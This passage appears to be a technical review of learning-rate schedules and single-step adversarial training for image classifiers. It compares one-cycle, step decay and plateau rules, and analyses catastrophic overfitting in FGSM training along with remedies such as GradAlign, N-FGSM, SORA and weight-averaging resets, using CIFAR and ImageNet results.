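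Smith's own version, 1cycle, finishes the cycle before the run ends, then lowers the learning rate to several orders of magnitude below its starting value over the remaining updates. Smith also lowers momentum as the learning rate rises and raises it again as the rate falls, for example from 0.95 to 0.85 and back. Wong and colleagues kept momentum at 0.9 and relied on lowering the learning rate to zero.

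### How much one-cycle saved in standard training

The one-cycle schedule became popular because Smith and Topin matched long step-decay runs with far fewer updates. Lengthening their one-cycle runs from 2,000 to 20,000 updates raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.7% to 92.7%. They also compared the schedules by epochs, using a 32-layer wide residual network:

| Epochs | Step decay | One-cycle |
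|---|---|---|
| 25 | – | 87.3% |
| 50 | – | 91.3% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| 200 | 88.7% | – |
| 400 | 89.8% | – |
| 800 | 90.3% | – |

Training for 50 epochs with a one-cycle schedule beat 800 epochs with step decay, but the advantage varied by network. On a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, one-cycle led by only 0.9 points at 100 epochs (92.2% against 91.3%).

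The step-decay baseline was probably weak. Li and colleagues reached 93.92% with a ResNet-18 in 100 epochs, using a single cut in the learning rate. One likely cause is batch size. Smith cites work suggesting that training depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. The runs in the table used batches of 512 images, and step decay started at a rate of 0.1, which by that ratio is equivalent to only 0.025 with the usual batch of 128. Part of one-cycle's advantage may therefore come from using a suitable rate rather than from the shape of the schedule.

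Batch size also affects what counts as a short run. Smith and Topin used batches of 1,000 images for most of their experiments. At that size, their best-known result, 92.4% accuracy after 10,000 updates, would have taken 200 epochs.

Weight decay limits how high the peak learning rate can go. Smith found that the network could train at rates up to 3 with a weight decay of 0.0001 or less, but not with 0.001. Smith's explanation is that high learning rates and weight decay both restrain overfitting, so a network that gets more of one needs less of the other. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually uses a weight decay of 0.0005, and lowering it reduces robust accuracy by several points in long runs. This leaves less room to raise the learning rate, and the peak of 0.2 is only twice the usual starting rate for step decay. One-cycle is therefore more likely to save compute in adversarial training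 by fitting a complete rise and fall into fewer epochs than by reaching very high rates.

### Reaching 45% robust accuracy

Wong and colleagues looked for the shortest one-cycle run that reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they listed two older recipes that had reached about the same accuracy with step decay:

| Training method | Schedule | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
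| PGD-7 | Step decay | 205 | 4,966 |
| PGD-7 | One-cycle | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | Step decay | 205 | 674 |
| Free, m = 8 | One-cycle | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM | One-cycle | 15 | 6.3 |

The PGD-7 run became about 284 times faster. Splitting this number into its factors gives

$$284\ \approx\ \underbrace{20.5}_{\text{fewer epochs}}\times\underbrace{13.9}_{\text{faster epochs}}$$

For free training, the 39-fold speedup likewise splits into about 2.6 times fewer epochs and 15 times faster epochs. A learning-rate schedule can't make an epoch faster, so only the reduction in epochs can come from one-cycle in each case. The faster epochs come from a different network, different code and lower-precision arithmetic.

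Even the factor of 20.5 overstates the benefit of the schedule's shape, because it compares the older recipe's full 205 epochs with the shortest run that reached the target, 10 epochs. The older run may have passed 45% long before it ended. It also used a different network, which could need more or fewer epochs to reach the same accuracy. The difference in attacks, however, favors the older recipe, since its networks faced only 20 PGD steps, while the newer ones faced 50 with ten restarts.

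The comparison lacks a control run that compresses step decay into 10 epochs on the same network. In standard training, Li and colleagues kept 96% of the clean accuracy when they shortened a step schedule from 200 epochs to 20. Compression alone could therefore account for much of the saving, and it is unknown how much the one-cycle shape adds.

The two slower one-cycle runs, 10 epochs of PGD-7 and 80 epochs of free training, each take 31,280 passes, while 15 epochs of FGSM take 11,730. PGD-7 makes 3,910 weight updates in those passes and free training makes 31,280, so each PGD-7 update brings far more progress toward 45%.

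Free training also gains less from a short schedule, possibly because it repeats each batch several times, which may be why its peak learning rate had to be so low. On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, Wong and colleagues gave free training the same learning-rate schedule and other shortcuts as FGSM. With equal compute, it reached at most 27.8% robust accuracy, against 30.2% for FGSM. The original free recipe reached 31.1% but took about three times as many passes. Wong and colleagues did not tune the shortcuts for free training, so a better setting may exist.

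### Diminishing returns

Raising robust accuracy above 45% takes much more compute. Wong and colleagues trained with PGD-7 for 40 epochs to reach 50.7%. The next table adds Rice and colleagues' best step-decay checkpoint for the same kind of network, assuming that training stops at epoch 110.

| Run | Passes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, one-cycle, 10 epochs | 31,000 | 45% |
| PGD-7, one-cycle, 40 epochs | 125,000 | 50.7% |
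| PGD-10, step decay, 110 epochs | 473,000 | 53.3% |

Increasing compute fourfold adds 5.7 points. A further 3.8-fold increase adds 2.6 points, and would probably add fewer if all the results came from the same test, because Rice and colleagues used a weaker, ten-step attack.

FGSM training levels off sooner than PGD-7 training. When Wong and colleagues doubled the FGSM run from 15 epochs to 30, robust accuracy rose only from about 45% to 46.1%. The 30-epoch run took 12 minutes and still produced a more robust model than 17.5 minutes of PGD-7. With a larger budget, PGD-7 produces the more robust model.

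### Why a longer cycle can be worse

One-cycle did poorly in the 200-epoch comparison by Rice and colleagues, where its best checkpoint was less robust than step decay's. They found that it works well in a shorter run. With FGSM, 50 epochs of one-cycle with a peak learning rate of 0.2 ended at 53.2% robust error, while a 200-epoch step-decay run reached 53.7% at best and ended at 59.8%.

The difference between 53.2% and 53.7% is about one standard error for 10,000 test images, so the two are effectively tied. One-cycle takes a quarter as many passes as the full 200-epoch step-decay run, or a bit less than half as many if step decay stops at epoch 110. It also needs no search for the best checkpoint, because its last one is about as good.

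This works only if the run is the right length. Rice and colleagues report that too few epochs leave the network undertrained and too many bring back robust overfitting.

Stretching a cycle also stretches its low-rate phase, which may be why their 300-epoch cycle did worse than the 200-epoch one. If the rate peaks at 0.2 after two fifths of the run, it spends the last 15% of the epochs below 0.05:

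| Length of run | Epochs below 0.05 at the end |
|---|---|
| 50 epochs | 7.5 |
| 200 epochs | 30 |
| 300 epochs | 45 |

In step-decay runs, robustness peaks within about ten epochs of the first learning-rate cut and then declines. A 50-epoch cycle ends before the network has spent about ten epochs at low rates, whereas a 200-epoch cycle keeps it at low rates for 30 epochs, during which it can memorize hard images.

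In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) seem at first to show a much larger advantage for one-cycle. They trained the same type of network with PGD-7 under both schedules. A 60-epoch one-cycle run reached 46.9% accuracy under AutoAttack in 464 minutes, while a 200-epoch step-decay run reached 37.9% in 1,565 minutes. On CIFAR-100, one-cycle reached 23.4% and step decay 17.0%, and one-cycle again took less than a third of the time.

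However, their step schedule first cuts the learning rate at epoch 60 and then continues for 140 epochs, which makes robust overfitting likely, and they mention no early stopping. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (Liu, 2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs with PGD-10 and step decay scored 47.9% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 41.1% at its last. A similar loss of 6.8 points would account for most of the nine-point gap between the two CIFAR-10 runs.

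Together, the two papers give a rough comparison under AutoAttack. The number of passes for the best step-decay checkpoint is again calculated as if training stopped at epoch 110.

| Schedule and checkpoint | Training attack | Passes | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-cycle, 60 epochs, last | PGD-7 | 188,000 | 46.9% |
| Step decay, 200 epochs, best | PGD-10 | 473,000 | 47.9% |
| One-cycle, 200 epochs, last | PGD-10 | 860,000 | 45.2% |
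| Step decay, 200 epochs, last | PGD-7 | 626,000 | 37.9% |
| Step decay, 200 epochs, last | PGD-10 | 860,000 | 41.1% |

The 60-epoch cycle comes within a point of the best step-decay checkpoint using 40% of the compute, and it beats a 200-epoch cycle that takes more than four times as many passes. Differences in code and in the training attack could easily shift these results by a point. The results still suggest that one-cycle does poorly at 200 epochs largely because the cycle is so long.

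### Warm restarts

A warm restart raises the learning rate to a high value after it has fallen, while keeping the current weights. Loshchilov and Hutter introduced the cosine schedule with warm restarts. The rate follows half a cosine wave down to near zero, jumps back up and falls again, often over a longer cycle each time. Other versions change the rate linearly, or lower the peak at every restart.

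Restarts are useful when the budget isn't known in advance. With cycles of 10, 20, 40 and 80 epochs, a single run produces settled networks at epochs 10, 30, 70 and 150. Training a separate network for each of those lengths would take 260 epochs instead of 150. But each restart raises the learning rate and unsettles the weights again, so a checkpoint taken soon afterward is of little use.

When the budget is known, the evidence from standard training favors a single decay over restarts. Loshchilov and Hutter got their lowest 200-epoch error on WRN-28-10 without restarts, and Smith and Topin could not reproduce their rapid training with the restart pattern. In adversarial training, repeated phases at a low learning rate could also give the network several chances to overfit.

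### AccelAT and the plateau rule

One-cycle and cosine schedules fix every learning rate before training begins. Nikfam, Marchisio and colleagues (2022), in *AccelAT*, instead lower the rate when accuracy stops improving. Their method works as follows:

1. Run a range test and start training at the highest suitable rate.
2. After each epoch, compare the current validation accuracy with its value over the last n epochs.
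3. If accuracy has risen by less than a chosen amount, reduce the rate by a fixed percentage.
4. Never let the rate fall below a chosen minimum.
5. Stop when accuracy is high enough or can't rise any further.

The learning-rate range test raises the rate exponentially over at least ten orders of magnitude. The recommended maximum is about ten times lower than the rate at which the loss is smallest, to keep training well clear of divergence.

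In the worked example, training lasts 100 epochs and starts at a learning rate of 0.01. The rule cuts the rate by 10% if accuracy doesn't rise by at least one point every ten epochs. Accuracy rises fast enough for the first 40 epochs but falls short at epoch 41, so the rate drops to 0.009. Accuracy then improves until about epoch 70, when a second plateau lowers the rate to 0.0081, where it stays until the end.

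The final rate in this example is still 81% of the starting rate, so the weights would get little of the settling that makes a short one-cycle run usable. Lowering the rate tenfold takes 22 cuts of 10%. The rule can cut the rate after every epoch during a long plateau, but it doesn't guarantee a low rate by the end of the budget.

The published pseudocode may also behave differently from the example because it resets the reference accuracy after every epoch. If both accuracies are ten-epoch averages, they share nine epochs, so the average rises by one point only when accuracy grows by ten points over ten epochs. The rule would then start cutting the learning rate much earlier.

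In adversarial training, a rule that lowers the learning rate when accuracy plateaus can miss robust overfitting if it monitors clean accuracy, which can keep rising while robust accuracy falls. Monitoring robust accuracy requires an attack after every epoch, and the rule may still respond wrongly. It treats a fall in accuracy as a plateau and lowers the rate further, although robust overfitting usually occurs at low rates.

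### Is AccelAT twice as fast?

Nikfam and colleagues state that AccelAT makes adversarial training up to twice as fast as existing techniques. Their clearest evidence for a twofold speedup comes from free training of a 20-layer residual network, where four other schedules (linear decay, exponential decay, one-cycle and warm restarts) matched the accuracy of the original step schedule in about half the time. The plots for this comparison show accuracy on clean images, so they don't establish that the networks were equally robust.

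Reaching the same clean accuracy with half the training is also unsurprising, since Li and colleagues lost almost nothing by halving a step-decay schedule in standard training. Simply shortening the original free-training schedule might have worked nearly as well.

A second experiment compares AccelAT itself with constant and one-cycle schedules. It has 36 runs, one for each combination of the three schedules, two kinds of network, two datasets and three attacks. Nikfam and colleagues plot accuracy on perturbed training images for nine of the runs, and describe the results on test images as comparable. AccelAT did better than one-cycle in some cases, especially with MobileNet, a small network designed for phones.

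Several features of this experiment make it a weak guide to the usual CIFAR-10 setting:

- The perturbation budget is 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 2.6/255, or a third of the usual budget. At such small budgets there is hardly any robust overfitting, so the schedule has less influence on the result.
- The networks had already trained on ImageNet. They needed only to adapt to new images, and their highest suitable rates were between 0.0001 and 0.001.
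- The attacks were PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for a small perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The experiment did not include AutoAttack.
- With a single run per combination, random variation could explain small differences between schedules.

The experiments in the AccelAT paper compare adversarial training under different schedules, and its introduction repeats the estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training. The abstract describes obtaining a robust model "faster than standard training", which could be misread to mean that adversarial training with AccelAT takes less time than ordinary training on clean images.

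A plateau rule could still be useful when nobody knows how long training should last. But these experiments don't show that it produces more robustness than a tuned one-cycle schedule for the same number of passes.

### One-cycle with a squared loss

Changing the loss function can make a long one-cycle run much more robust. Liu replaced cross-entropy with a rescaled squared loss:

$$L=k\,\big(f_y(x)-M\big)^2+\sum_{j\neq y}f_j(x)^2$$

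Here f_j(x) is the network's score for class j, y is the correct class, and k and M are constants. The loss is smallest when the correct class has a score of M and every other class has a score of zero. Cross-entropy has no such target and keeps falling as the gap between the correct score and the others grows, so the network can become ever more confident about images it has memorized. Liu found that networks trained with the rescaled loss were less confident in the correct class.

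Liu also tested an ordinary squared loss, which measures the distance between the network's class probabilities and the correct label. All the runs below trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with PGD-10, and the figures are accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Loss | Step decay, best | Step decay, last | One-cycle, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.9% | 41.1% | 45.2% |
| Squared | 48.4% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
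| Rescaled squared | 45.5% | 42.0% | 48.6% |

With every loss, one-cycle ended at least three points above the last step-decay checkpoint. Compared with the best step-decay checkpoint, it was worse for cross-entropy, about equal for the ordinary squared loss and 3.1 points better for the rescaled squared loss. The best schedule shape can therefore depend on the loss, even with the same compute.

The gradual rise in learning rate probably explains part of the last result. Under step decay, the rescaled loss made gradients explode at the usual starting rate of 0.1, so Liu lowered that rate to 0.001. One-cycle trained successfully with a peak of 0.2 because it began near zero. Step decay with a short warm-up might also have worked, but Liu did not report it.

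Liu's full recipe, SimpleAT, combines the rescaled loss, the one-cycle schedule and random erasing, which removes part of each training image. It reached 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. A stronger set of image changes raised this to 51.5%, and weight averaging raised it to 52.3%. In all three versions the last checkpoint was the best, so early stopping was unnecessary.

SimpleAT makes long one-cycle runs worthwhile, but it doesn't suit a small budget. Its 200 epochs with PGD-10 take about 860,000 passes, 27 times as many as the 10-epoch PGD-7 run. On CIFAR-100, Liu also trained a faster version with a single-step attack, which reached 26.6% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2.0 hours, compared with 27.9% in 10.3 hours for PGD-10. Liu did not report how either version performs when shortened to 10 to 60 epochs.

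### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no comparison of learning-rate schedules for adversarial training at equal compute. Recent papers more often use one schedule for every method they test. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) trains all its CIFAR networks for 100 epochs and cuts the learning rate at epochs 80 and 90. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* uses one 110-epoch step schedule throughout, although its subject is fast training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses cosine decay without restarts for a 16-layer network and selects checkpoints by their accuracy on perturbed validation images.

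Using the same schedule for every method can favor some methods over others. A method that resists robust overfitting may benefit from a longer run, while one that overfits early may do best with a short cycle. In Liu's results, for example, the rescaled squared loss looks worse than cross-entropy at its best checkpoint with step decay, but better at the last checkpoint with one-cycle.

The search also found no adversarial-training test of schedule-free optimizers, which replace the planned decay with a form of weight averaging. The closest evidence on newer optimizers is the comparison in which Muon was well ahead of stochastic gradient descent after 10 to 15 epochs. That comparison shows which is better for a 15-epoch budget only if both optimizers had schedules that ended at epoch 15, because stochastic gradient descent does much better in a short run when its learning rate has time to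 fall.

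## Single-step attacks and the sudden collapse of robustness

FGSM needs only two passes per batch, so it is the usual choice for very short runs, but it also limits how long a run can last. At some point the network's accuracy under PGD can fall to almost zero within one epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Unlike robust overfitting, this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, is sudden, and afterwards the network misclassifies even its training images when PGD perturbs them.

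*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a 30-epoch run on CIFAR-10 in which robustness collapsed around epoch 23. PGD accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken the collapse for rapid progress.

Wong and colleagues made FGSM training usable by starting the attack from a random perturbation. In their experiments, final accuracy under PGD was 0.00% with a zero start and 44.01% with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the comparison with five random seeds and got 0.02% and 45.10%. They also found that the random start only raises the perturbation budget at which training fails. Plain FGSM worked for budgets up to 6/255. Random-start FGSM worked up to 9/255, just above the usual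 budget of 8/255, but its final accuracy was zero at 10/255.

### Why the single step stops working

The FGSM step gives the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within the budget, because the gradient is then the same everywhere along the way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image x and the gradient at a random point x + η within the budget:

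$$\cos\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y),\ \nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)$$

In the 30-epoch run it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so the two gradients became almost perpendicular.

Once the loss curves this sharply, it can rise over the first few levels of the step and fall again before the end. The full step then overshoots the peak and produces an image that the network classifies easily. In a collapsed network, *SORA* found low accuracy when FGSM moved pixel values by 2 levels and high accuracy when it moved them by 6. Training on the overshot images does not correct the weakness at 2 levels.

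FGSM works early in training because randomly initialized networks are close to linear at this scale. An untrained ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85. The collapse doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters that were responsible.

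Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model with a version of PGD-10 that forces every pixel change to exactly +ε or −ε. The model reached 50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5% with ordinary PGD-10, so training with a multi-step attack works without the added variety.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller. Starting at random, stepping by α and clipping to the budget gives a root-mean-square change per pixel value of

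$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac13+\frac12\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon}\Big)^2-\frac16\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon}\Big)^3}$$

With a random start, the recommended step of 10 levels and a budget of 8, the root-mean-square size of the perturbation is 7.1 levels, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so the single step fails less often. At a step of 16 levels the size is back to the full 8, and Wong and colleagues saw collapse when they made the step too large. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels reached 45.4% robust accuracy, about the same as the 45.6% with a random start. With a step of 8 levels, it reached only 36.4%.

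N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, is hard to reconcile with this explanation. It adds random noise of up to 2ε, takes a step of ε and doesn't clip the result. If the noise and the step are independent, the root-mean-square change is about 12 levels, roughly 50% larger than in plain FGSM, yet N-FGSM is much less prone to collapse. *SORA* attributes this to the variety of perturbation lengths. A network trained on perturbations of one length can fit that length alone, and noise makes this harder. Shorter steps and more varied ones may both help prevent collapse, for different reasons.

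### The gradient-alignment penalty

Training can directly enforce the requirement that the loss stay nearly linear. GradAlign, a method from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, multiplies one minus the gradient alignment by a constant (0.2 at a budget of 8/255) and adds the result to the FGSM loss. Robustness did not collapse even in runs of 200 epochs, although robust accuracy declined slightly in longer runs, as expected from robust overfitting.

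The penalty is expensive because it depends on gradients with respect to the pixels. To update the weights, the program has to differentiate those gradients again, which made training about three times as slow as FGSM. That is roughly the time of six passes per batch, twice what PGD-2 needs. The next table gives accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, averaged over five seeds without early stopping:

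| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD-2 | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD-10 | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At 8/255, PGD-2 was at least as robust as GradAlign with about half the computation. GradAlign's penalty becomes worthwhile at 16/255, where some PGD-2 runs also collapsed.

On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at any budget up to 6/255. Random-start FGSM collapsed at 6/255 around epoch 3 and ended with 0.1% robust accuracy, compared with 20.6% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these runs with other seeds, so the collapse may have been bad luck, but a random start clearly does not guarantee that training will avoid it.

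### How long a run can last

Longer runs give a network more chances to collapse. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, started 25 runs of random-start FGSM on a 100-epoch step-decay schedule, and all collapsed by epoch 70. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, trained for 110 epochs, and their random-start run also collapsed at about epoch 70. Pan (2026) provides the most detailed record of a collapse, using plain FGSM, in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*.

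| Experiment | Start of attack | Schedule | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Zero | One-cycle, 30 epochs | Epoch 23 |
| Jia and colleagues | Zero | Step decay, first cut at epoch 100 | Epoch 20 |
| Pan | Zero | One-cycle, 100 epochs | Epochs 19–21 |
| Jia and colleagues | Random | Step decay, first cut at epoch 100 | Epochs 70–74 |
| Li and colleagues | Random | Step decay, first cut at epoch 50 | Before epoch 70 |

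Li and colleagues argue that a network fits a weak attack more easily when the learning rate is small. This is plausible, since low rates also lead to robust overfitting, but the table shows that collapse doesn't require a low rate. Both collapses that Jia and colleagues saw happened while the rate was still 0.1. Plain FGSM collapsed near epoch 20 in all three experiments, although the rate was falling in the 30-epoch cycle, constant in the step-decay run and probably still rising in the 100-epoch cycle. The amount of training may therefore matter more than the rate at the time. Collapse can also come earlier than epoch 20. In *SORA*, a plain FGSM run collapsed after about 3,800 updates, or roughly ten epochs with batches of 128. None of these experiments varied the learning rate while keeping the length of training fixed.

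Long runs don't always collapse, either. Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch FGSM run, which also used step decay, ended at 40.2% robust accuracy. It may have avoided collapse because its attack step was different, or by chance.

The schedule has to reach its low-rate phase before robustness collapses. Jia and colleagues planned their first cut for epoch 100, but random-start FGSM collapsed before then. Its best checkpoint, taken while the rate was still high, scored 37.1% under AutoAttack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 42.8% from a 30-epoch one-cycle run, with just over a quarter of the passes Jia and colleagues had planned. The one-cycle shape may not be the reason, since in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the runs that survived past the cut at epoch 50 all had a better best checkpoint than a 30-epoch one-cycle run. A 30-epoch cycle reaches its low rates sooner and usually ends before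 the collapse.

### Repairing or preventing a collapse

Some runs that appear healthy collapse briefly and recover. Li and colleagues found this by testing a network every ten batches. Its robust accuracy dropped sharply near the end of training and recovered within a few batches, too quickly to show up in tests run once per epoch. Li and colleagues think the random start helps mainly by making such recoveries likely.

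Their repair method builds on this. Every 20 batches, it attacks one batch of validation images with PGD. If robust accuracy has fallen by more than ten points, training switches to PGD-10 until the network recovers, then returns to random-start FGSM. This made a long step-decay run possible, in which a ResNet-18 reached 48.4% robust accuracy against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts after 28 minutes of training. A 30-epoch one-cycle run without the repair reached 46.1% in 12 minutes, and PGD training reached 51.7% in 166 minutes.

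The checks increase the number of passes by a quarter, since twenty batches of FGSM training take 40 passes and one ten-step attack adds ten more. Li and colleagues nevertheless report the same speed per epoch as without the checks.

Jia and colleagues try to keep the attack strong from the beginning. Their method stores the attack gradients for each training image from all earlier epochs and uses them to choose the starting perturbation. It also penalizes differences between the network's outputs at the starting and final perturbations. Training for 110 epochs took 73 minutes and reached 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the last checkpoint was the best. PGD training reached 48.7% in 265 minutes.

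The penalty contributes more than the remembered start. With the remembered start alone, the best checkpoint scored 44.0%, while a random start plus the penalty gave 46.8% and no collapse. Storing perturbations for a whole dataset takes a lot of memory, so on ImageNet Jia and colleagues reused the perturbations of the previous batch.

### Weight drift

In Pan's plain FGSM run, PGD-10 accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. To see what happens to the weights, Pan repeated the training and saved both the current weights and their exponential moving average every 100 batches. The average used τ = 0.9995, so it covered roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs.

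Between two successive checkpoints, the PGD-10 accuracy of the current weights dropped from 44% to 11%. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of a PGD-10 attack went from 0.82 to 0.00, so FGSM was no longer pushing images anywhere useful. The averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% under PGD-10 throughout. (Pan first recomputed the statistics that the averaged network uses to normalize its layers. Without this step it performs at chance level.)

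Pan also measured what lies between the two networks. Write w for the current weights, w̄ for the average and a for a number between 0 and 1. The points

$$w(a)=\bar w+a\,(w-\bar w)$$

form a straight path from the robust network to the collapsed one. Along this path the training loss, with the attack recomputed at each point, stayed within 7.5% of its level. Robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value, with the sharp drop beginning between a = 0.6 and a = 0.8. Gradient descent corrects the weights only where the loss has a slope. Pan concludes that almost nothing holds the weights in place along this direction, so the noise from sampling batches can carry them out of the robust region.

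The path may be less flat than a 7.5% change in loss suggests. Pan's training setup uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the probability in each label evenly over all the classes. If the measured loss includes this, it can't fall below about 1.44, while a network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.8, a change of 7.5% would cover more than a third of the remaining distance to the minimum. The doubling of FGSM accuracy in the run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion also suggests that a collapse eventually lowers the training loss. The weights may drift at first and then keep moving in the same direction because doing so reduces the loss.

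Averaging cancels random fluctuations around a fixed point, but it doesn't cancel a random walk. The average of all the walk's positions so far still has a third of the variance of the latest one. Pan's argument for why averaging helps misses this distinction, because it treats the drift as random motion that cancels out. A moving average should instead follow the drift with a delay, which is closer to what Pan's data show. In 11 published CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and did not collapse within 100 epochs in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed 1 to 29 epochs later in all nine runs for which Pan could measure the delay.

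### Resetting to the averaged weights

The delay leaves time to restore the model. After every epoch, Pan's rule compares the current PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images with the best so far. If the current accuracy is more than eight points lower, the program replaces the current weights with the averaged ones and continues training. It resets the weights at most five times, with at least three epochs between resets.

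Resetting even one epoch late can ruin a run. Healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best, while collapsing runs always fell at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch. In one run, a threshold of eight points triggered the reset at the first bad epoch, and the network finished at 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the reset came one epoch later, when the average already included some of the damage, and the run ended at 7.9%.

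The reset doesn't rescue plain FGSM, which reached only 38.3% with it because the average drifts too. Pan therefore combines it with a stronger single-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. This needs an extra forward run per batch. Pan compares the result with published results from a benchmark with 100-epoch runs, all under AutoAttack:

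| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| Best earlier single-step method | 50.1% | 26.6% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% |

One of Pan's runs took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 for PGD training, so Pan matched PGD in roughly half the time. The saving could be larger elsewhere, since Jia and colleagues measured a fivefold difference between PGD and random-start FGSM, close to the 5.5 expected from the pass counts for ten attack steps.

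Most of this accuracy comes from the penalties, not the resets. No reset occurred in any CIFAR-100 run, and on CIFAR-10 only one of four runs triggered any. Two of the four seeds had collapsed without the rule. One of those survived with the rule even though no reset occurred, so its survival was luck. The rule would probably have missed that seed's original collapse, because validation accuracy had stayed at 59% while accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 7.6%. Pan calculates that four successes in four runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The main evidence for the reset is the one seed it rescued, which a reset at a fixed epoch also saved.

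### N-FGSM and SORA

SORA, the method that *SORA* proposes, changes the length of the attack step during training. It compares two gradients that FGSM training computes anyway, one at the starting point of the attack and one at the perturbed image. From these it keeps a running estimate v of how linear the loss is along the attack direction, with v = 1 for a perfectly linear loss. The largest step for the next batch is

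$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(2\epsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

or 2ε if v is 1 or more. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*. At a budget of 8/255, the method allows the full 16 levels as long as v is above about 0.68. If v falls to 0.5, the limit is about 10 levels, and at zero it is about 5.

The cosine between the same two gradients gives an early warning of the collapse and takes almost no extra compute to measure. In one plain FGSM run, it began to drop about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. It could replace the PGD checks in Li and colleagues' repair method.

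*SORA* compares the methods under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The PreActResNet-18 in the table is a ResNet-18 that normalizes each layer's input instead of its output.

| Training | Passes per batch | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 42.5% | 14.2% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 45.3% |
| SORA | 2 | 43.8% | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 42.3% | 42.2% | 42.7% |
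| PGD-10 | 11 | 46.2% | 46.5% | 47.2% |

The average of 14.2% and standard deviation of 20 points are what three runs would give if one reached 42.5% and two collapsed to zero. A small change of architecture was thus enough to make a reliable recipe unreliable.

N-FGSM and SORA are tied on CIFAR-10, and with two passes each they should take nearly the same time. The tie makes sense because SORA almost always used its maximum step on this dataset, so it adapted little. N-FGSM's 47.8% in Pan's table comes from longer runs with a different training recipe, so it doesn't show that N-FGSM is better than SORA. The methods differ on less familiar data. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, N-FGSM fell to 1.9% while SORA reached 35.5%. But N-FGSM was more than two points better with a WideResNet on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, so SORA isn't always the safer choice.

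### Counting failed runs and monitoring

If a share p of runs collapses and each failure means starting over, a usable network takes 1/(1 − p) runs on average. Pan's method without resets failed in half its runs, so unless something catches the collapse, a usable network would take about 2.1 hours, as long as PGD training. For random-start FGSM on ResNet-18, one run in three succeeded, so a usable network takes the equivalent of about six passes per batch instead of two. PGD-10 needs 11, but the FGSM network is four points less robust.

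Restarting also requires detecting the collapse. Attacking 1,000 validation images with PGD-10 after each epoch takes about 80 passes, or a tenth of an epoch of FGSM training. Pan counts this as no extra compute because the benchmark already does it to choose checkpoints. An attack with fewer steps would take less compute but can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed.

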